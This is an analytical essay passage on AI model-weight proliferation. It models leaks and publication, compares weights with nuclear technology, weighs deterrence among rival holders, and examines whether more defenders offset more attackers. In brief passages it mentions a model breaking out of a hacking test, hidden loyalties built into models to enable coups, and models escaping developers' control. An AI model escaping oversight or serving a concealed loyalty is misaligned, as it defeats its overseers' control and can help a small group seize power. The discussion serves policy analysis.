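Anyone who has the weights can sell them, lose them to a thief or hand them to a partner, and whoever receives them can do the same. The number of holders can therefore grow even if nobody else trains a model. Suppose each holder passes the weights to new effective holders at an average rate of r a year. With n holders, about rn new ones appear each year, so the number grows like money at compound interest. Starting from n₀ holders, the expected number after T years is

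n₀ × e^(rT)

and the expected number of holder-years is

n₀ × (e^(rT) − 1)/r

If r is 0.2, a holder passes the weights on once every five years on average. After five years, there are an average of 2.7 holders for each original one, and together they have accumulated 8.6 holder-years, compared with 5 if there were no leakage. The table gives the expected holder-years for each original holder.

| Period | No leakage | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
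|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 10 years | 10 | 13 | 32 |
| 20 years | 20 | 34 | 268 |

Expected exposure is proportional to the initial number of holders, so twenty original holders produce twice as many expected holder-years as ten at any given leak rate. Doubling the period from five to ten years has a much larger effect, nearly quadrupling the exposure when r is 0.2.

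Slowing leaks can reduce holder-years more than excluding a holder. Five original holders with a leak rate of r = 0.2 accumulate 43 holder-years in five years. Removing one of them cuts the total by 8.6, while halving the leak rate of all five cuts it by 10.5.

Leaked copies may also be more dangerous than the originals, because they tend to go to thieves and their customers. If each original holder has a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and each later holder has 1 per cent, leaked copies account for 88 per cent of the expected hazard over five years but only 42 per cent of the holder-years.

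### Publication as a one-way step

If a holder posts the weights on the internet, everyone with suitable hardware can become an effective holder at once, without this gradual growth. Suppose each holder has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of publishing the weights, on purpose or through a leak. With ten holders, the chance that at least one publishes them is 18 per cent a year. The table shows how this adds up over five years if fifty groups start using the weights as soon as they are public.

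| Original holders | Chance of publication in one year | Chance within five years | Original holders' own holder-years | Expected holder-years from the fifty groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 25 | 54 |
| 10 | 18% | 64% | 50 | 93 |
| 20 | 33% | 87% | 100 | 143 |

Each original holder adds more exposure because it might publish the weights than by using them itself. As with misuse, each additional holder adds less than the one before.

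If one holder is much more likely to leak than the others, it accounts for most of this risk. Suppose nine holders each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of publishing the weights and a tenth has a 15 per cent chance. The chance that at least one publishes them is 19 per cent, about the same as for ten holders at 2 per cent each. Halving the chance for all nine secure holders lowers the combined chance only to 17 per cent, while halving it for the tenth lowers the combined chance to 12 per cent.

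Later security improvements cannot reverse publication. If the ten holders at 2 per cent all became perfectly secure after two years, there would be a one in three chance that the weights had already been published. The improvements would protect their next models, but groups that had downloaded the weights would keep them. The same applies if the ten have separately trained models of similar ability, since publishing any one of them makes that ability public.

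### How long groups keep secrets

The 2 per cent rate is only an illustration. One attempt to measure how often insiders give secrets away comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, considered a secret known to N people, each of whom has a chance p per year of exposing it, deliberately or by accident. The chance that it comes out within t years is

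L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the N people exposes the secret in a given year. When Np is small, L is close to Npt, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk, as with the hazards of identical holders. Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did.

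| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee experiment, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest leak rate, no more than about 2,500 people can share a secret for five years, or 125 for a century, while keeping the chance of exposure below 5 per cent. For AI, the formula gives the chance that someone with access to the weights leaks them within five years.

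| People with access | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

For a developer with a thousand such people, the yearly chance is 0.4 per cent at the lowest rate and about 20 per cent at the highest. The 2 per cent used above falls between these, but a fiftyfold range is too wide to confirm it.

Critics challenged both the mathematics and the data. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, noticed that for groups that shrink over time, Grimes's curves rose and then fell, which would mean that a secret could become less exposed. Grimes fixed this in *Correction* (2016) by adding up φ over time instead of applying its final value to the whole period. The original version overstates the risk for a group that grows. If the number of people with access rose steadily from 1,000 to 2,000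 over five years, the corrected formula gives a risk of 3 per cent at the lowest rate, and the original gives 4 per cent. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases when the rate in one was over fifty times higher than in the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

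Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which makes p too high if many others never did. Hagen also objected that Grimes counted entire organisations as knowing the secret, which makes p too low. If only 3,000 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the rate would be ten times higher. Nobody knows which error is larger.

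Hagen also points out that a leak often fails to expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was helping the NSA collect data on a vast scale, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. This objection doesn't apply to weights, because a posted model works whether or not anyone believes the person who posted it.

The people who exposed Grimes's three scandals wanted to stop wrongdoing, whereas an engineer who trusts the company has no such reason to leak its weights. But Grimes left out exposure by outsiders, and hackers can steal weights without an insider's help, so his formula covers only part of the leak rate.

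### Leaks of weights and of nuclear technology

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists had the smaller versions running on laptops. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

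LLaMA's weights leaked much sooner than Grimes's rates would suggest. Even if Meta had approved a thousand people in the first week, one leak would be a rate of about 5 per cent per person per year, some 200 times his highest estimate. A single event can't establish a rate, but a higher one is plausible because outside researchers risked much less by leaking than an employee would.

A similar leak followed in January 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models. Both leaks made the weights public immediately, so the publication model fits better than gradual growth.

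The spread of nuclear technology fits the growth formula better. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took home designs for the centrifuges and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a shipment of parts on its way to Libya.

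Counting Pakistan as the only holder in 1975 and all four states as holders in 2003 gives a growth rate of about 5 per cent a year, excluding any undiscovered transfers. The rate might be higher for weights, which are much easier to use than a centrifuge design. Libya bought equipment for years without getting a working enrichment plant, while a copied model runs as soon as its new holder has the right chips. Khan's network handled all three sales, so leaks from a single holder, Pakistan, accounted for the whole increase.

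The clearest recent theft of weights was from Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others and has over 10,000 business customers. It was breached twice in October 2026. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that intruders first used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and that for a few accounts the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". In the second breach, they reached Fireworks' machines through an outside cloud provider. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) specifies that the stolen data included the weights of unfinished models.

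Fireworks did not say whose models these were, and an unfinished model may be of little use, so this was probably not a theft of frontier weights. The second breach still matters for estimating r because a developer that keeps weights on another company's machines takes on the leak rates of that company and its suppliers. Counting only developers therefore understates the number of places from which weights can leak.

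The three leading developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, do not appear to have confirmed any theft of their closed weights in about twelve combined holder-years since the start of 2023. Under the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratories, which divides three by the years observed, the true rate of theft could still be as high as 25 per cent a year. This record is therefore compatible with r = 0.2, and it would not include undetected thefts.

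### What slows leakage

Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. If open-weight models match a closed model's abilities in about six months, a leaked copy gives its new holder only a short head start. Over six months, leakage at r = 0.2 adds 5 per cent to the original holders' exposure, compared with 72 per cent over five years. The growth formula therefore matters most for abilities that stay closed for years, for instance because governments forbid developers to publish the weights.

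Falling training costs also reduce the incentive to buy stolen weights for anyone who can wait, but they add holders by letting more actors train their own models. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years.

The file's size is a smaller obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At one byte per parameter, sending the weights over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes two and a half days, compared with about five hours for the whole LLaMA family. A longer transfer gives the victim more chance to notice it, but an employee could carry the same file out on a portable drive.

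Few recipients have the computing power to run such a model at a dangerous scale, which limits the number of effective holders. If only fifty actors could use the weights, and a transfer to one that already had them did not add a holder, ten original holders with r = 0.2 would become about 20 after five years instead of 27. They would accumulate 74 holder-years instead of 86.

The intruders at Fireworks seem to have valued computing power above the models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes them as a well-known criminal group motivated by money. 杨 reports that such groups steal the access tokens that let customers use AI models, then resell the access and leave the victims to pay for the computing. A stolen account can be worth more than stolen weights to a thief who has no data centre to run them.

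Many thieves also have reason to keep weights to themselves. A state that steals a model to catch up with its rivals would lose the advantage by sharing it, and a criminal who sells a copy creates a competitor who can sell it too. If recipients never passed the weights on, only the original holders would leak, and each would account for T + rT²/2 holder-years. At r = 0.2, that is 7.5 over five years instead of 8.6, and 20 over ten years instead of 32, so secrecy among thieves has a small effect at first that grows with time. It also makes publication less likely, although a thief who wanted to embarrass the developer, or who believed everyone should have the model, could still post it.

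## Whether rival holders deter and check one another

In the calculations so far, each extra holder adds its own hazard and its own chance of leaking the weights. An extra holder can also make the others less dangerous, because rivals can expose one another's mistakes, take one another's customers and threaten to retaliate. If this effect is strong enough, one holder may be more dangerous than three.

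### The danger of a single holder

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, is a lead large enough to give its owner complete control of the world. *Against racing to AGI* counts misuse of such a lead as a catastrophic risk even if the AI does exactly what its owners want, because a small group could use it to dominate everyone else. The paper also questions whether the first developer to reach that level could dominate the others.

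Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute, described in 2025 how AI could help a small group seize power within one country. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, and enough refusals can stop a coup. AI systems that did the same work would remove this obstacle. Leaders might make an AI workforce loyal to them personally, or insiders might build a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. A few people might also keep exclusive access to the AI abilities most useful for a coup, such as hacking and weapons design. A rival with an equally strong model helps most in this last case, because access is then no longer exclusive. It helps less against a hidden loyalty in a model that the army already uses.

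A sole holder may also make mistakes that nobody else can notice. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that a model had broken out of a hacking test, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases, and the search led to repairs for several developers. A sole holder would have had no rival's disclosure to prompt such a search.

Rivals can check one another only if different people control them. Five companies that all take orders from one government count as five holders for the risk of accidents and leaks, but they are no check on that government.

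Hadshar and Davidson applied this reasoning to proposals for merging the leading Western developers into one project. A merger would end the race between those companies, but it might push China to race harder. Thieves would have fewer places to steal weights from, but the remaining one would be a more valuable target. They found the net effect on both racing and theft unclear. They thought a merger would clearly concentrate power, so they tentatively preferred several projects. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports merging, as does the fact that fewer holders mean fewer chances of a leak.

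*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the dangers of four possible arrangements. "Lock-in" means a harmful regime or set of values becoming permanent.

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private developers, little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| States threaten to sabotage rivals' AI | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
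| International halt to frontier AI | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, rate a single national project as less risky than many developers for misuse, but more risky for war and lasting tyranny.

### Waltz's argument that more may be better

Political scientists have debated a similar question about nuclear weapons for over forty years. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a gradual spread would be better than either no spread or a rapid one, mainly because nuclear weapons make the damage from war enormous and easy to predict. In 1914, Germany and France had evenly matched armies, and each hoped to win. A government facing nuclear weapons doesn't need to estimate the balance of forces so carefully, because losing even one or two cities would outweigh almost any gain. Waltz also argued that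 nuclear weapons remove a common cause of war by reducing the need to conquer territory for protection.

For deterrence to work, part of a state's nuclear force must look able to survive an attack. The state must not have to fire early on a warning that may be false, and its weapons must be safe from accidental or unauthorised use. Waltz thought small states could meet these conditions because warheads are easy to hide and move, and that ten real weapons and ten dummies might be enough. Doubt about whether a strike would destroy every weapon deters an attacker. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest.

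His argument gives less support to a world of many strong AI powers than its title suggests. He opposed rapid spread because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. He attributed the peace since 1945 partly to there being only two great powers. With three or more, he argued, alliances shift and nobody can be sure who threatens whom. He expected ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states eventually, but thought the newcomers would be too weak to change the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union.

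### What the formal models can predict

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assumed that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may become nuclear, while fear of retaliation makes this unlikely between two nuclear states. In their model, as more states get the weapons, the chance that a conflict turns nuclear rises at first, then falls to zero when every state has them.

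The number of unequal pairs, in which only one state has nuclear weapons, rises and then falls as more states acquire them. Ten states form 45 pairs. Nine of these are unequal when one state has nuclear weapons, 25 when five do, nine when nine do, and none when all ten do.

The risk falls to zero only if nuclear states never fight a nuclear war with each other. If a pair of nuclear states had a fifth of the risk of a pair in which only one was nuclear, ten nuclear states would be as dangerous as ten states with a single nuclear power, because 45 pairs at a fifth of the risk equal nine at full risk. With 190 states, the break-even point is about one ninety-fifth. Universal armament is therefore safer than a single nuclear power only if deterrence almost never fails.

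*Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (Intriligator and Brito, 1981) also treated the question formally. In *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996), the same two economists urged caution about all such models, because a model must predict how much each state's chance of starting a war changes, and most models in economics and political science can't do that. For example, if five states have the same chance of deliberately starting a nuclear war, adding a sixth lowers the total chance only if the chance falls by more than a sixth for each of the five and the newcomer has the same reduced chance. Brito and Intriligator also think that accidents and other inadvertent behaviour probably matter more than deliberate attacks.

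### Sagan's reply from organisations and accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan replied to Waltz in a book they wrote together, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* and first published in 1995. His reply centres on accidents, and he argues that the military organisations that look after the weapons follow fixed routines and pursue their own interests. He concludes that without strong civilian control, these organisations are likely to fall short of the conditions for stable deterrence.

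Sagan gives three cases in which the Soviet armed forces failed to hide weapons for this reason. In 1962 construction crews in Cuba laid out missile sites in the same patterns they used at home, which American analysts recognised. Analysts also found missile silos inside the Soviet Union because each site had the same triple security fences and wide curves in its entry road. In the 1970s the Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages through an undersea cable to a submarine base, and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable, and the US Navy could then follow Soviet missile submarines, supposedly the safest part of the Soviet force.

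American organisations also came close to disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis, a radar operator ran a test tape that simulated an attack, and officers at the North American air defence command believed a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa. In Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without outside authorisation, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. The routines behind these incidents stayed in place, and American commands repeated many of the same dangerous operations during a nuclear alert in 1973.

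Safety measures can cause accidents. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling over a radar station in Greenland so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had begun. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed near the station with four thermonuclear weapons on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but one would have looked like the attack the crew was there to detect. The AI break-ins of 2026 also arose from a safety measure, since the developers were testing how dangerous their models were at hacking.

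Deterrence gives people a reason to prevent such accidents, but that reason was strongest during the Cuban crisis and the accidents still happened. A blog post on the debate, Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), calls it an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, argues from the same imbalance that a theory can predict most cases correctly and still be a bad basis for policy if its few failures are nuclear wars. He also thinks that nuclear weapons stabilise and destabilise at the same time, so the sensible question is how the two effects trade off.

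### What the conflict records show

Statistical studies offer some support for deterrence, but less than researchers once believed. In *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior* (2007), Asal and Beardsley found that crises were less likely to end in war when more nuclear states took part. They warned that this doesn't mean adding nuclear states to a crisis can prevent war, and that their data have no bearing on other dangers of proliferation. In *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), which covered all crises from 1945 to 2000, they found that a nuclear state's opponents held back from violence. States with a nuclear weapons programme were involved in more crises, which suggests that the period before a rival catches up is especially tense.

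A 2009 study by Robert Rauchhaus implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation*, traced the size of this effect to a computational error. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and that a nuclear state paired with a non-nuclear one had more minor conflicts. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data and found that the extra aggression by nuclear states was not robust to other methods, but that nuclear states were less often the target of military disputes.

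Researchers disagree partly because they have few relevant cases. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) lists 44 pairs of nuclear states among more than 15,000 pairs of states, and 25 of the 44 had no conflict in the data. The paper tests whether states that deter each other from nuclear war fight more conventional conflicts. Because a pair like Tanzania and Turkey is a poor comparison for India and Pakistan, Bailo and Goldsmith built an artificial comparison for each of three hostile pairs, using data from other pairs. Only one of the three fitted the hypothesis.

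None of this measures the risk of nuclear war. No such war has happened since a second state got the bomb in 1949. By the rule of dividing three by the years observed, 77 years without one are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 3.9 per cent. At that rate, a nuclear war within twenty years would be more likely than not. The actual risk may be far lower, but the absence of nuclear war so far can't establish that.

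### Four conditions that AI weights may not meet

Nuclear deterrence depends on the victim's ability to retaliate after an attack. Model weights are easier to hide than missiles, but a holder can't use them to retaliate without a data centre, and large data centres are hard to hide. Waltz also relied on the fact that better missiles don't make older ones obsolete, since missiles mostly don't fight each other. AI systems might fight each other. A much stronger model could find the flaws in a weaker rival's computers and block its attacks, so a holder that fell a year behind might lose its power to retaliate even if its weights were safe. Deterrence between AI powers would then require them to stay close in capability, and in the race models that closeness makes leaders cut corners.

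Deterrence also requires the attacker to expect that the victim will identify it. If an attacker would gain G from an attack and has a probability q of suffering a punishment that does it harm C, the threat works when qC is larger than G. If q is 90 per cent, the harm has to be only slightly larger than the gain, but if q is 5 per cent, it has to be more than twenty times the gain. Waltz thought no state could count on remaining anonymous after a nuclear explosion. Cyberattacks and engineered viruses are harder to trace, and once a model's weights are public, knowing which model the attacker used hardly narrows the list of suspects.

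The threat of retaliation is weaker still if victims sometimes blame the wrong state. If they punish the guilty state 60 per cent of the time and a given innocent state 20 per cent of the time, a state lowers its chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points by not attacking. Waltz, however, thought weak states would be more careful because another state might use someone else's anonymous attack as an excuse to strike them, as he imagined happening to Libya.

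When few actors hold the weights, each can watch the others. The number of pairs grows from one with two holders to ten with five and 1,225 with fifty. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, doubts that Cold War experience applies even to a handful of regional nuclear rivalries.

Finally, deterrence works only if the threat can influence whoever would cause the harm. Waltz's argument assumes rulers who want to have a country left to rule. Aum Shinrikyo's leader expected the world to end and had no cities for anyone to threaten. An accident involves no decision to attack, and a model that escapes its developer's control may not care what happens to the developer. The prospect of punishment can make a company spend more on safety, but its staff can still miss a flaw they didn't think to look for.

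These limits matter more as the number of holders grows. Suppose deterrence removes a share d of each holder's hazard. Then n holders are safer than one alone only if d is more than 1 − 1/n, which is a half for two holders and 90 per cent for ten. If rivals cannot reduce accidents, escapes and anonymous misuse, and these make up more than a tenth of each holder's hazard, ten holders are more dangerous than one even if deterrence eliminates the rest.

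### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to win sole control of a vastly superhuman AI would expect its rivals to stop it before it succeeded. The rivals could start by spying and covertly corrupting training runs, then attack a data centre's power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort.

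Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack, whereas this threat is meant to stop a rival from getting the weapon. It resembles the preventive strikes that Waltz considered unpromising. To stop a nuclear programme by force, a state must destroy it completely, strike again later or occupy the country. Waltz judged that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had made Arab states more determined to build a bomb and more secretive about it. A developer that loses a data centre can likewise rebuild it, or continue from a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

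Barnett and Scher think the arrangement could slow AI development but doubt it is stable. Rivals must be able to see and damage one another's projects. They probably can while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security also has to be strong enough to keep weights from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to get in. Barnett and Scher assign this arrangement the same risk of war as a single national project.

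The threat of sabotage also becomes harder to manage as more states can carry it out. Suppose each state independently has a 2 per cent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival is about to win, and strikes if it does. With two such states the chance of a mistaken strike is 4 per cent a year, and with ten it is 18 per cent. The unilateralist's curse applies to sabotage here as it does to publication. Sabotage also does nothing about weights that terrorists or criminals already have. At best, it lets two or three great powers restrain one another.

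### An illustration of the two dangers together

A simple formula combines the danger of too few holders with the danger of too many:

risk = a/n + b·n

Here n is the number of holders and the risk covers a fixed period, such as ten years. The first term is the chance that someone seizes power or makes a disastrous mistake that no rival corrects. It equals a for a sole holder and halves each time the number of holders doubles. The second term adds b for each holder, to cover the hazards that rivals can't reduce. The third column of the table is calculated with invented values, 10 per cent for a and 0.4 per cent for b.

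The last two columns add an outlier, a holder that no threat can deter. In one, the fourth holder to arrive has a hazard of 10 per cent over the period. In the other, each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being an outlier with a hazard of 20 per cent, which raises the average b to 1.38 per cent.

| Holders | a/n | Total risk | Total if the fourth holder is an outlier | Total if any holder might be an outlier |
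|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 5% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 2% | 4.0% | 13.6% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 5.0% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 8.5% | 18.1% | 28.1% |

Without an outlier, the risk is lowest at √(a/b) = 5 holders and changes little between three and eight. If governments can see that the fourth applicant is dangerous but can't skip it, they do best to stop at three. If that applicant already has the weights, five holders is still best, but the risk is more than three times as high and depends little on the number of other holders. If governments can't tell which applicants are dangerous, the best number falls from five to three.

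Going from one holder to two lowers the first term by five points, while going from ten to twenty lowers it by only half a point and adds four points to the second. At fifty holders the total is about 20 per cent, nearly all from the holders' own hazards. A case for dozens of holders would need a benefit that keeps growing with the number of holders, such as stronger defence against attacks.

Dividing a by n is only a guess at how rivals check one another. If each rival instead had an independent 70 per cent chance of stopping a would-be dictator or catching a fatal mistake, the first term would be 10 per cent for one holder, 3 per cent for two and 0.9 per cent for three, and the best number of holders would be four. Rivals that collude, or that answer to the same government, might not lower the first term. If extra competitors also made the race more reckless, b would rise with n and the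 best number would be smaller. Someone who thought permanent tyranny twice as bad as the other catastrophes could double a, which would raise the best number to seven if a is still divided by n.

Inspectors, courts, journalists and a developer's own staff can expose a plot or a failed safety test without holding weights, and they add little to the risk of leaks. If they halved a from 10 to 5 per cent, the best number of holders would fall to four and the risk to about 2.9 per cent, which is lower than the risk with any number of holders when a is 10 per cent.

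## Whether more defenders with the weights offset more attackers

Dozens of holders could be safer than a few if each new one strengthened everyone's defences. Supporters of open-weight models often argue that this would happen because people who want to protect computers and patients greatly outnumber those who want to harm them, so defenders should gain more when everyone gets the same tool. They usually cite the precedent of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and repair.

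In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that publishing ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, but expect the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models become more capable. Publishing a model lets holders remove its safeguards and teaches attackers about weaknesses they would not easily have found. Flaws in AI models also take a long time to study and seldom have a simple fix.

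These objections mostly concern protecting people from the published model. Defenders can also use the model to protect other things, such as web browsers and hospitals, and the argument that more defenders offset more attackers needs a separate test for those uses.

### When growth on both sides favours defence

The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender find A and D of them at random, the attacker can expect to have

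A × (N − D)/N

zero-days. With 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 if each side finds 10, and 25 if each finds 50. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it has none. Extra effort helps the attacker at first, because two small searches seldom turn up the same flaws. Later the defender has found nearly everything, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call defensive saturation.

The same reasoning works for numbers of holders. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, each holder finds a random 5 per cent of them, and the defenders share their findings. With a attackers and d defenders, the expected number of flaws that at least one attacker has found and every defender has missed is

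1,000 × (1 − 0.95^a) × 0.95^d

The table assumes ten defenders for every attacker. The last three columns show how many flaws the attackers can use if the program's maintainers fix all, half or an eighth of what the defenders find.

| Attackers | Defenders | All fixed | Half fixed | One in eight fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 47 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 66 | 90 |
| 5 | 50 | 17 | 122 | 200 |
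| 10 | 100 | 2.4 | 202 | 351 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.02 | 321 | 561 |

If maintainers fix every flaw defenders find, more defenders do offset more attackers. The danger rises slightly as holders are added, then almost disappears. If maintainers fix only half, the danger keeps rising as holders are added, even though defenders still outnumber attackers ten to one. Even when every flaw defenders find is fixed, ten attackers have a 91 per cent chance of knowing at least one flaw that a hundred defenders missed, which matters if one flaw is enough.

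Holders of the same model will also tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours the defender, since attackers then find fewer unfixed flaws. But it also means that a hundredth defender with the same model adds less than the table suggests, and that an attacker with that model is more likely to find a flaw that defenders have found but not yet fixed.

Defensive saturation does not happen everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could happen in missile defence, where interceptors miss and get in one another's way. If a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, one missile in ten gets through on average, so doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the damage at any scale.

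### Software flaws and engineered diseases

Software comes closer to saturation than most fields because one person's fix can protect everyone who installs it. But writing and installing a fix takes time, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was, as in the Firefox test that Epoch AI described. The NotPetya attack of June 2017, which did about $10 billion of damage, spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier.

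One unfixed flaw can be enough for a break-in. NotPetya is nearly an example of one flaw being enough for a catastrophe under California's billion-dollar threshold, but it also spread using stolen passwords. An attack that killed a large part of humanity would need far more than one software flaw.

Many organisations are slow to install fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes defenders invest. Leading technology companies do, but an attacker who invests anything has the advantage over an organisation that invests nothing. Another thousand defenders with the weights would do little for a hospital that still runs unsupported software.

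Defending against engineered disease is more like missile defence, and a single release could be enough for a catastrophe. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. A year later, about four in ten people worldwide had not received a dose. Better models might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them.

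*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that defenders with a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to create. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work. Some defences work against many diseases at once, such as filtering indoor air, testing sewage for new viruses and having DNA manufacturers check their customers' orders. These might approach saturation, but they depend far more on equipment and money than on who has model weights.

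### What AI has done for defenders so far

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. That model was also much better at attacking. In Anthropic's tests on Firefox, it produced a working attack 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts.

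Fixes have come much more slowly than discoveries. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent to be real. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about one in eight. Openwall (2026) quoted totals for May of 1,596 reported and 97 fixed. Between the two dates, maintainers fixed about three flaws a day and received about 21 new reports a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining reported flaws.

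That estimate is rough because Anthropic misses some fixes and some reported flaws may not need fixing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its totals in November after finding many duplicate reports.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, is sceptical about the quality of the findings. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws in one sample as critical or high-severity, but the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that highly. Of five flaws that Mythos reported in the widely used program curl, only one was a real vulnerability. Eighteen other flaws had fixes before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, describes a case in which another AI security company had already supplied the fix. Garrity still considers the models very useful for finding flaws. There are too few people to check and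 repair what the models find, and more holders would mostly add to the backlog.

Mathematical proof could shorten it by ruling out whole classes of flaw at once. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build software. The project took a few weeks. Such work used to take years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

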